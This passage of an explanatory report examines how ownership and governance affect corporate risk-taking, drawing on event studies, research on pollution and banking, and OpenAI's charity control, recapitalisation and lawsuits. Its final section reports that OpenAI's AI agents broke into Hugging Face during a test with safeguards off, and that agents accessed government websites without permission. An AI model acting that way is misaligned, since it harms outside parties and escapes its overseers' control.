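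The rise on 30 November also has several possible causes. MSCI, which compiles widely followed stock indexes, was adding Anthropic on 1 December, and index funds often buy just before such a change takes effect. The stock had already gained about 11% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

There were also rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought the claims overblown. But investors who believed them may have bought the shares because Anthropic's AI seemed more powerful than they had thought, not because the company was being cautious. Amodei's essay also proposed new regulation, so even if the essay caused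 the shares to rise, investors may not have been responding to the delay.

Economists deal with coincidences like these through event studies. They first use past trading to estimate how a share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return is what remains:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

Here *α* is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and *β* is how strongly the share follows the market. Researchers then compare the abnormal return with the share's ordinary daily swings, and average abnormal returns over many similar announcements so that the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out.

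The Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45% on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). If Anthropic normally moved twice as much as the index (a *β* of 2), the market's rise would account for about 3 percentage points of its 15.86% gain, leaving about 13 unexplained. But that *β* is a guess. Anthropic had traded for only six days before the announcement, far too few to estimate *β* or how much its share price normally moves in a day. A sound event study of this delay is therefore impossible for now, and a single announcement could not show how investors respond to safety decisions in general.

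Even a reliable abnormal return would measure only what investors expected to earn. They might welcome a delay only because it made lawsuits or strict regulation less likely. Six weeks is also a short delay. Amodei called it substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but shareholders who accept six weeks might still object to a year.

Amodei has said he will extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January. The price reaction to an extension would be somewhat easier to interpret, because MSCI's and Nasdaq's index changes will be over by then.

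## Statistical studies: ownership and risk in other industries

Anthropic has been a listed company for only a few weeks, too short to show whether its new owners have changed how it behaves. In other industries, researchers can compare thousands of companies over many years. Some studies measure how much of the owners' money a company puts at risk, others measure how much harm it does to other people, and a few look at whether it keeps a purpose other than profit after its founder has gone. The same kind of owner can do well on one measure and badly on another.

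It is usually hard to measure how owners affect a company's risk because owners choose their companies. If cautious people buy safe companies, cautious owners and safe companies will go together even if the owners have no effect on risk. The more convincing studies therefore use events that changed the owner, or what the owner could lose, for reasons unrelated to how risky the company already was.

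### Owners with many companies

In theory, an owner with investments in many companies has less to lose if one of them fails. Faccio, Marchica and Mura (2011), in *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking*, tested whether companies with such owners take more risk, using data on 46,691 European companies, most of them in Britain, France and Spain. They traced each company's shares through chains of holding companies to find the owner with the most votes, then counted the other companies in which that owner held shares. More than half of these large owners held shares in only one company. To measure risk, they took a company's annual profit as a percentage of its assets, subtracted the average for its industry and country, and calculated how much the result varied from year to year.

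Companies with more diversified owners had less steady profits. When the owner held shares in nine times as many companies, the typical swing in profit was 7.8% larger, a small increase in absolute terms, from about 5.4 percentage points to 5.8. Faccio and colleagues also compared each owner with themselves at other times, which removes fixed differences in temperament. In that comparison, the swing was 5.4% larger when the owner held shares in ten times as many companies.

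They also looked at two events that changed an owner's portfolio. Heirs who took over from a controlling owner held slightly fewer companies than their predecessors, and profits became steadier. When an owner made a large acquisition, profits at the companies he already owned became less steady. Both results fit the theory, but they are much too large for diversification to be the main cause. The last column of the table gives a rough prediction, calculated by applying the result from comparing owners with themselves to the change in the average portfolio.

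| Event | Companies in the owner's portfolio | Typical swing in profit (percentage points) | Actual change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An heir takes over (84 cases) | 4.1 before, 3.8 after | 4.09 before, 3.50 after | −0.59 | −0.01 |
| The owner makes an acquisition (2,185 cases) | 14.5 before, 21.9 after | 5.00 before, 5.51 after | +0.51 | +0.05 |

An heir is usually younger than their predecessor and may run the company differently for many reasons. Someone buying companies may also be expanding the ones they already own.

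Nearly 95% of the companies in the sample were private. In listed companies, the link between the owner's diversification and how much profit varied was close to zero, about a tenth as strong as in private ones. Faccio and colleagues had expected a weaker link there, because controlling families are more likely to manage private companies themselves. The study is therefore weak evidence about index funds, which hold a few percent of a company's votes and don't manage it. It is more relevant to a founder who keeps control but moves his money into other investments.

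Supervoting shares let dominant shareholders sell much of their stake and diversify while keeping control. *Large shareholder diversification, corporate risk taking*, by Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka, examines companies that switched to unequal voting rights. Where the dominant shareholders sold a lot of their stock, the companies later increased their capital spending, as the theory predicts. However, shareholders who were already planning to expand the company may have changed the voting rights for that reason.

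This evidence does not show that diversified owners harm other people. Faccio and colleagues regard the extra risk as good for economic growth, because an owner whose wealth is all in one company may turn down profitable projects that could ruin him. A company's profits may also be volatile because it is trying new products.

### Owners with more power

Luc Laeven and Ross Levine seem to have found the opposite in *Bank Governance, Regulation and Risk Taking* (2009). They studied about 270 large listed banks in 48 countries and measured how far each was from insolvency with a score:

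*z* = (return on assets + equity as a share of assets) / standard deviation of the return on assets

A bank with a *z* of 10 would become insolvent only if its return fell ten standard deviations below its average. Banks whose largest shareholder had a bigger stake tended to have a lower *z*, meaning a greater risk of insolvency.

The two studies can be reconciled. Bank managers who want to keep their jobs often prefer to avoid risk, and a shareholder with a large stake can overrule them. That shareholder may also have many other investments. Faccio and colleagues found that owners with larger stakes were only slightly more likely to hold fewer companies, and that with diversification held constant, larger stakes were also associated with more volatile profits. Risk seems to rise with an owner's power over the company and fall when all the owner's wealth is in it. Founders often have both,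 and the evidence on them is mixed. Ronald Anderson and David Reeb found in 2003 that American companies with large founding-family shareholders had riskier operations, which surprised researchers who expect such families to be cautious because they are undiversified.

Banks are a useful comparison for AI because other people pay when a bank fails. Laeven and Levine found that deposit insurance, under which a public scheme repays savers, was associated with more risk only in banks with a powerful owner who could take advantage of it. From 2004 to 2008, banks with shareholder-friendly governance were closer to insolvency than other banks, especially if they were large and their government could afford to rescue them. Giving shareholders more power over managers may therefore make a company more dangerous if it can pass its losses on to others.

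Countries differ in many ways besides who owns their banks, and those differences could distort the bank study's result. Laeven and Levine tried to deal with this by predicting each bank's ownership from that of other banks in the same country, but anything else those banks had in common could still distort the result. The pattern is also weaker in samples that include small banks.

### When a parent company escapes the bill

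A court ruling provides better evidence on limited liability. The Superfund law of 1980 lets the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make polluters clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million per site. Many companies run their plants through subsidiaries, and if a subsidiary cannot pay, the EPA may try to collect from the parent. Some federal appeals courts used to allow this if the parent controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court limited such claims to parents that had operated the polluting plant themselves.

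The ruling changed little in regions where the courts already took the narrower view. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) therefore compares plants in those regions with plants elsewhere whose parents had just gained protection. It compares plants with the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals. Over the next five years, the plants with newly protected parents increased their toxic ground pollution by 5% to 9% relative to the others. They also did 15% to 17% less to make their production processes cleaner. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution came from taking less care rather than from making more goods.

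The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries close to insolvency and in those whose parents were near financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. It was also larger where the parent was listed and where executives' pay rose with the volatility of the company's shares. Shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time the Supreme Court heard the case, which suggests that investors valued the protection.

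This is strong evidence because plant managers did not choose the ruling. But Akey and Appel measured pounds of chemicals, not illness, and they studied parent companies, not individual shareholders, who had limited liability before and after the case. The effect is also modest, perhaps because permits, inspectors and neighbours still restrained the plants.

How careful a bank was could depend on what its managers personally stood to lose, as it did in nineteenth-century New England. Until states changed their marriage laws, a banker's creditors could take property that his wife had brought into the marriage. *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, compares bankers who married before and after the change. Banks run by men who married after it, and so had more property out of creditors' reach, borrowed more and lost more in the depression of the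 1870s.

Companies that know about a danger are not necessarily more careful. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017), Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales used documents from lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont, which had released a toxic chemical for decades. They concluded that polluting was the profitable choice given the chance of being caught, even though prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health.

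Stricter liability can also have side effects. Akey and Appel cite an argument by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins that the threat of very large claims encourages companies to leave dangerous work to separate firms. If those firms are small, the people they harm may be unable to collect damages.

### Listed and private polluters

Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, asked whether listed companies pollute more than private ones. They matched EPA records for 2007 to 2016 with companies' accounts and focused on greenhouse gases because the polluter bears almost none of the damage. They separated independent private companies from those owned by private equity funds, which buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them a few years later.

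Independent private companies emitted less than similar listed ones, but how much less depends heavily on the measure.

| Comparison | Emissions of independent private companies relative to listed ones |
|---|---|
| Average per company, no adjustment | 47% lower |
| Average per dollar of revenue, no adjustment | Higher |
| Per company, adjusted | 33% lower |
| Per company, adjusted, largest emitters only | 72% lower |
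| Per facility, adjusted | 8% lower |
| Per facility, adjusted, largest emitters only | 77% lower |

The adjusted figures account for differences in industry, state, year, size, debt and the share of assets in buildings and equipment. Before these adjustments, private companies emitted more per dollar of revenue, partly because more of them were in heavily polluting industries. Shive and Forster also paired each private company with the listed company of the most similar size in its industry, and the private companies still emitted less. Private companies were also less likely to receive EPA penalties, although that result was weaker in the paired sample.

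Companies owned by private equity funds were not clearly cleaner or dirtier than listed ones, so being unlisted was not enough to make a company cleaner.

The main weakness is that the private companies in the data differ from private AI developers. Only about 8% of the companies with emissions records were private and independent, and among the energy companies the most common type was a cooperative owned by its customers. Customers who own part of the local power station may breathe its smoke, so they have a reason to want it clean that a distant founder or venture investor lacks. Private AI developers have mostly been venture-backed, so they are not necessarily cautious, and this evidence does not show that Anthropic became more dangerous by listing.

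Shive and Forster also compared listed companies with one another. Emissions were higher where the share price reacted more strongly to quarterly profits, which suggests that short-term pressure matters. Emissions were lower where mutual funds held more of the shares and where boards were larger. If being listed does make companies pollute more, professional investors are probably not the reason.

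### Buyers in a hurry

Private equity funds have a strong financial motive and a short time to act on it. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell, Constantine Yannelis and colleagues studied what happened when such funds bought American nursing homes, using the records of patients on Medicare, the government health insurance for older people.

Nursing homes owned by private equity took in healthier patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have been misleading. The researchers instead relied on people's tendency to choose a nursing home near where they live. Of two equally ill people, the one who lives closer to a home owned by private equity is more likely to go there. Using these differences in distance, the researchers estimated that going to such a home raised the risk of dying during a short stay or soon afterwards by about 11%.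 These homes also cut nursing staff and complied less well with care standards.

The method works only if living near a private equity home is unrelated to a patient's chance of dying, except through the choice of home. The estimate also applies only to patients whose choice depended on distance, who may differ from other patients. Deaths are still much harder to dispute than a score for social responsibility, but because patients are customers, their deaths are not strictly external harm.

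In other industries, private equity ownership seems to have made people safer. Shive and Forster cite Shai Bernstein and Albert Sheen, who found that restaurants' health inspections improved after private equity funds took them over, and Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw, who found the same for workplace safety. This is probably because poor safety loses these owners money. A restaurant that makes its diners ill loses customers, and injured workers are expensive for their employer. Nursing homes have less to lose, because patients are often too ill to judge the care or move elsewhere, and the government pays the same for a badly run home. The evidence as a whole suggests that profit-seeking buyers improve safety when accidents cost them money and neglect it otherwise.

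### Index funds and carbon emissions

In theory, universal owners should want companies to do less damage to one another. *The Big Three and corporate carbon emissions around the world* (Azar, Duro, Kadach and Ormazabal, 2021) looked for signs of this among BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the "Big Three" managers that run most of the world's large index funds. It found that they concentrated their private talks on large emitters in which they held a significant stake, and that companies where they owned more of the shares went on to emit less.

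That result supports universal ownership more than the theory's critics would expect, but the cause is uncertain. Large, well-known emitters also face pressure from governments, customers and campaigners. The link also grew stronger in later years, after the three managers had publicly promised to act on environmental and social issues. Their portfolios were already broad before then, so the promises may have mattered more than the breadth. Vanguard left the fund industry's main net-zero alliance in 2022 and BlackRock followed in 2025, so later data might show a weaker link.

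Evidence from other funds also suggests that an investor's aims matter. Companies cut emissions when funds with environmental goals bought more of their shares, but not when the holdings of other funds changed. The environmental funds seem to have achieved this by pressing companies to change, and selling polluters' shares may even have increased emissions. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2021) found that plants reduced their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions after environmental activists targeted the companies that owned them, and that air quality improved within a mile of the plants. The companies spent more on pollution control, and the researchers found no sign that the reductions came from lower production.

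These activists could ask for a specific piece of equipment and later check a public record of chimney emissions, which investors worried about an AI catastrophe cannot do.

### Owners who want something besides money

Much less research deals with owners who say profit is not their main goal. In *Love or Money?* (2002), Fiona Scott Morton and Joel Podolny surveyed California winery owners about why they were in the business. Those who cared more about non-financial rewards, such as the pleasure of making good wine, were more likely to make high-quality wine. They could also make the top of the market less attractive to others, because it is hard to earn a normal return when competing with people who will accept less.

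The study of winery owners shows that a founder's stated motives can predict what a company does, even though people may flatter themselves in surveys. But winemakers enjoy good wine, and customers pay extra for it. An AI developer may get neither benefit from a safer model if most of the danger is to other people. Founders who say they would accept lower returns have also not kept profit-seekers out of AI, where the expected profits are enormous.

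A founder's motives also have to last after the founder is gone, and some Danish founders tried to ensure this by leaving a controlling stake to a foundation, which has no owners and must follow its founding document. Foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Novo Nordisk's foundation has about 28% of the economic rights and 77% of the votes, and it spends its dividends mainly on research and other good causes.

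In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn compared Danish companies owned by foundations with other companies. The foundations rarely sold control, and their companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer. These differences suggest patience and make foundations the best evidence that an owner without shareholders of its own can last for generations.

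These findings are weaker evidence that foundations cause companies to last. Founders usually set up a foundation after their company has succeeded, so foundation-owned companies were often better than average to begin with. Danish law and tax rules have also favoured the arrangement, and a Danish regulator supervises the foundations. In a separate study, Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies did better financially when the foundation kept some distance from the company, for example by having different people on the two boards. The design of the foundation therefore also seems to matter.

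Survival also doesn't show that a company is careful, since a company can last for a century while doing a lot of harm. A foundation whose purpose includes a successful business may even want it to move faster. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave after a dispute with the foundation, which wanted a more thorough change of the board. The company had been losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in obesity drugs. The foundation thought the board had been too slow to respond and used its votes as an impatient investor might have.

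### Supervoting shares as a company ages

American founders usually rely on supervoting shares instead. Lichtenberg reports figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Of all the companies that went public that year, 41% had unequal share classes, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

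Technology companies that have listed with unequal votes since 1980 have beaten comparable stocks by an average of about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class of shares have fallen behind by 2.4 points. This difference is not good evidence that unequal votes raise returns. Founders with the most promising companies are best able to insist on keeping control, and a few very successful companies can raise an average a great deal.

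The advantage also seems to fade over time. *The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, found that companies with unequal votes were worth more than similar companies without them when they listed, but that the difference disappeared within about a decade. *Sticking around Too Long?* (2019), by Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely, found a similar decline in value, and also found that older companies with unequal votes fell behind in profit margins, innovation and productivity. Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported in 2018 that seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent supervoting shares were worth less than those whose supervoting shares were due to expire.

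A founder's judgement may become outdated, or he may have sold most of his stake and so lose less from bad decisions. Companies that choose an expiry date may have had better governance from the start, which would make the date look more beneficial than it is.

All these studies measure what the company is worth to its investors. A founder who used his votes to spend heavily on safety for the public's sake would lower that value, and so would one who wasted the money on vanity projects, so a lower value does not show which of the two happened. The studies are good evidence that unchecked control tends to become more expensive for other shareholders, but they do not show whether it protects a mission.

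### From everyday harm to rare disasters

The result on limited liability probably applies to AI better than the others do. It requires only that a company could do more damage than it can pay for, which happens even with ordinary pollution. Akey and Appel mention three Superfund claims of between $2.1 billion and $4.8 billion in which the polluter filed for bankruptcy and the EPA recovered a fraction of the money. An AI accident could be a thousand times more expensive. The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI, because regulators were watching the plants in the study, and an AI developer with less supervision might respond more strongly.

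If diversification affects risk in AI as it does elsewhere, the effect looks too small to matter much. Suppose the risk of an AI accident rose in the same proportion as the variability of profits did in Europe. A 3% risk would then rise to about 3.2% if the owner invested in nine times as many companies. But the European estimate is an average over thousands of ordinary business decisions. A founder facing a single decision that could ruin him may care far more about what else he owns.

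Pollution also differs from an AI accident because it is certain to happen. A plant manager knows roughly what the plant will emit, and the owner can decide how much to accept. With AI, much depends on how likely the owner thinks an accident is, and none of these studies tests how ownership affects that judgement.

Collecting enough data on AI disasters to show whether ownership affects their risk would take too long to be useful. Suppose that one kind of owner has a 1% chance of a catastrophe with each release and another kind has a 3% chance. Researchers would need about 760 releases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of significance. If six developers each made four major releases a year, collecting enough releases for both groups would take more than sixty years, and about thirty of those releases would have ended in catastrophe.

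Researchers could instead count smaller failures, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. These happen often enough to compare, but may have different causes from large failures. Developers also discover and report most of them themselves, so the most careful company might appear to have the worst record.

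## OpenAI: a charity's control tested by investors and staff

OpenAI is only one case, but a long one. A charity has legally controlled it since 2015, while OpenAI's need for money has grown from millions of dollars a year to the $122 billion it raised in March 2026. Donors, investors, employees and two state governments have all tried to influence how the charity uses its control.

### From donations to investment

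OpenAI's founders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. In their December 2015 launch announcement, they said they wanted AI to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They expected human-level AI to do either great good or great damage, and wanted a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Donors pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in total. Musk gave $38 million of that, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

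By 2017 the founders realised they would need far more computing power than donations could buy. They agreed that OpenAI needed a profit-making arm but disagreed about who should control it. Musk wanted a majority stake and the job of chief executive, according to emails that became public through his later lawsuit. Sutskever wrote to him in September 2017 that the plan could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at most tasks. In the same email, Sutskever asked Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. Musk replied that the others should either leave and start something themselves or keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

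In early 2018 Musk proposed taking control by acquiring a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. IBTimes Australia reports that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, and Musk left the board that year. All four founders said they had the same mission, but they did not trust one another to control OpenAI.

OpenAI created its profit-making arm in 2019, with the charity in charge. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the charity. OpenAI told investors to view their investment in the spirit of a donation. Only a minority of the charity's directors could own a stake in the business, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

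In 2019 OpenAI was worth far too little for the cap on returns to make its investors cautious. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would raise a 100-fold cap to 600-fold in about ten years. The cap was therefore mainly a promise about who would get the money if OpenAI became enormously valuable.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors, Sutskever and three outsiders, made the decision without Brockman, the board's chairman. They had the legal right to do so. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no vote, and neither did the other investors or the staff.

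The day after the dismissal, investors and employees were pressing the board to take Altman back, according to Fan and Nguyen. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. On 20 November Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research laboratory. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who came. Mira Murati, the first interim chief executive, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, both signed the letter.

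Many employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put their planned share sale to Thrive Capital in doubt. Shares worth $1 million at the start of 2023 would have sold for about $2.8 million. In the letter, employees gave other reasons, such as the board's lack of competence, and rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe. Loyalty to Altman and the wish to complete the sale were both reasons to sign, so the number of signatures does not show which mattered more.

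The directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive, but they gave way because they could not make staff work for his replacement. If the staff had left for Microsoft, they could have continued the same research at a company with no body charged with protecting OpenAI's mission, and Microsoft already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. The charity would have kept control of a company with almost no staff. Helen Toner, one of the directors, reportedly told executives that even OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. That may have been true if the staff had dispersed, but it was hard to defend when one large competitor had offered to hire them all.

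Altman returned on 22 November under a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, one of two people the staff letter had proposed as directors. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI said the firm had attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is strong evidence that a guardian cannot easily force an unpopular decision on staff who have other jobs to go to. It is weaker evidence about whether a guardian could stop a dangerous release, because staff might accept a two-month delay far more readily than the loss of a popular chief executive.

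### How the charity kept control

In December 2024 OpenAI's board announced a plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the charity would no longer control. Investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns, and part of a $40 billion funding round in 2025 depended on OpenAI restructuring by the end of that year. The directors responsible for the charity's mission were thus prepared to give up its control of the business to raise money.

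The attorneys general of Delaware and California stopped them. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's intended beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta. The department is describing its own success, and former employees and campaigners had also fought the plan. But only the attorneys general could credibly threaten to block it.

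Under the final deal, completed in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation without a profit cap. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim on the profits above the cap for a stake of about 26%. It also received the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, which would value the company at over $5 trillion.

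The exchange makes the Foundation better off if OpenAI is an ordinary commercial success and worse off if it comes to dominate the economy. Suppose, to simplify, that all the capped claims together came to $2 trillion. If OpenAI ended up worth $1 trillion, the Foundation would have received nothing under the old arrangement, whereas a 26% stake would be worth $260 billion. If OpenAI ended up worth $20 trillion, the Foundation would have received $18 trillion under the old arrangement, whereas a 26% stake would be worth $5.2 trillion.

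The Foundation now makes and loses money like other shareholders, so it has no special financial reason for caution. Its stake has probably shrunk. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion. If that includes the $122 billion raised in March and the Foundation bought none of the new shares, the round cut its stake from 26% to about 22%.

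The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of stock called Class N, so a smaller stake does not reduce that control. According to OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors while it holds this stock. It can also remove them, though the agreement does not say that only the Foundation can do so. The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change its stated mission, sell the business or create most new kinds of shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's board can choose to give up the Class N stock.

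### What directors may weigh

The most unusual condition requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety or security questions. The table compares this rule with the usual ones.

| Type of company | What directors weigh in a decision about safety | Who can take them to court |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware corporation | Long-term value for stockholders | Stockholders |
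| Public benefit corporation | Stockholders' returns, the people affected and the stated public benefit | Stockholders with a large enough holding |
| OpenAI | The mission alone | The attorneys general, through their oversight of the charity and its agreements |

In the hypothetical release, someone who counted everyone's interests would approve if a successful launch gave customers more than about $86 billion of benefit beyond the price they pay. A director who must ignore the shareholders' gain would need about $155 billion, which is the expected harm of $150 billion divided by the 97% chance of success. OpenAI's rule is therefore stricter, at least on paper, than one that counts everyone's interests.

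Directors could still consider money on mission grounds if they believed that humanity is safest when OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals, and that it needs revenue to do so. The agreement also leaves open which decisions count as safety questions. A board would surely apply the rule to the release of a model that could design a weapon. But it might treat a tight launch schedule or the safety team's budget as ordinary business, even though either could make an accident more likely.

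Much therefore depends on who applies the rule. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board. In the same article, the law professor Jesse Fried says these directors are no more constrained than those of 2023, though he doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen had the opposite worry, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

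The attorneys general tried to limit the overlap between the two boards. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI said in September 2024 would become an independent board committee, can stop a release even if the model passes the company's own risk tests. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. Delaware also required that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, have no seat on the company's board. In September 2026, about a month before that deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and to the safety committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

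California gets some information that the law on public benefit corporations does not require companies to publish. OpenAI must publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The state also gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. The notice does not let the state veto either step, but it gives the state time to go to court if it objects.

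### Musk goes to court

As a donor, Musk had no vote on any of this. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and later Microsoft, accusing them of "stealing a charity". He wanted the court to remove Altman from leadership and undo the change to a profit-making business. By then he owned a competitor, xAI, so OpenAI's lawyers called the case an attempt to sabotage a rival.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict on 18 May 2026 was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. The time limit for suing starts when a person knows, or reasonably should know, of the harm. The cut-off dates for Musk's three claims were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, all before the launch of ChatGPT. The jury found that any harm to him had come before those dates.

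The court reached its verdict without having to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). OpenAI had argued that it never made a binding promise to remain purely a nonprofit, and that it could not have paid for its research as one. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. xAI's existing appeal there concerns a separate case about trade secrets.

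Musk is an awkward defender of the charity because his 2017 and 2018 proposals were for a profit-making OpenAI under his control. But the time limit for suing would also be a problem for a more sympathetic donor. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps over several years, each with a plausible explanation. A donor who sues at the first step has little evidence of a broken promise, but may miss the deadline by waiting for more. Early backers without shares therefore have to rely mostly on attorneys general to enforce a mission.

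### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 tests the new structure while the company is still private. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test for which OpenAI had turned off its normal safeguards. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of the training of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It kept larger runs on hold for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August, under new security rules.

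On 7 August OpenAI also slowed the release of Astra because the model was so good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously slowed a release over cyber risk. OpenAI released Astra in September but restricted access to the model's most powerful hacking tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

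Later that month OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. It again paused training its most advanced models. On 28 September it said it was holding back an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more persistent at finishing tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because of the risk of unauthorised behaviour, as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*.

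OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not given a figure. The decision on GPT-6.1 probably cost less than it seems, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6. The company in the hypothetical release, however, has no recent model to sell while it waits.

### Why OpenAI put off its listing

When OpenAI filed its paperwork in June 2026, it said it might wait to list because some things would be easier as a private company. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing safety. He told Fortune it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", as Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Some AI researchers had just put the chance of AI killing everyone at 10% or more. Altman said he didn't know how anyone could calculate such a number, but that companies must not let "egos or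 incentives for profit" get in the way of reducing the risk, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026).

The timing suggests safety was not the only reason. In August, a month before this interview, the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", but left open an earlier date if business went well. According to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026), she also said the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility. OpenAI had a difficult first half of the year because Anthropic was winning over its business customers. Brockman has described a recovery since the summer, and a recovering company has a commercial reason to wait for better results before it publishes its accounts.

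Putting off a listing also does little to free a company from investors. Infobae's *OpenAI ya vende más a empresas que a usuarios* (2026) reports that OpenAI stepped up its private fundraising after the delay and was seeking up to $30 billion. Private investors want returns too, and they can set conditions on a funding round, as they did before the recapitalisation. OpenAI avoids a daily share price and quarterly reports for another year, which may make it easier to announce a costly pause. However, eleven days after listing, Anthropic announced a delay of its own.

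### Did the charity make the difference?

The strongest evidence that the structure works comes from Musk's trial. Kolter testified that his committee had formally asked for two model delays, that its questions had delayed other models too, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that wants the charity to keep real control, finds this encouraging but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The trial ended in May, so both formal delays came before the Hugging Face incident, at a time when OpenAI was under much less public pressure. Kolter was also testifying in a case where OpenAI had strong reason to show that its charity mattered.

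The other explanation is that OpenAI became cautious because its agents' actions had embarrassed it. The July pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and the September pause came with the disclosures about government websites. The decision on GPT-6.1 fits less well, because OpenAI held the model back before it had harmed anyone outside the company. But Beaumont traces that delay to concerns among OpenAI's researchers, so the Foundation's directors may have done little more than agree to it. OpenAI's caution in 2026 may therefore owe more to employees who helped defeat the charity's board in 2023 than to the board.

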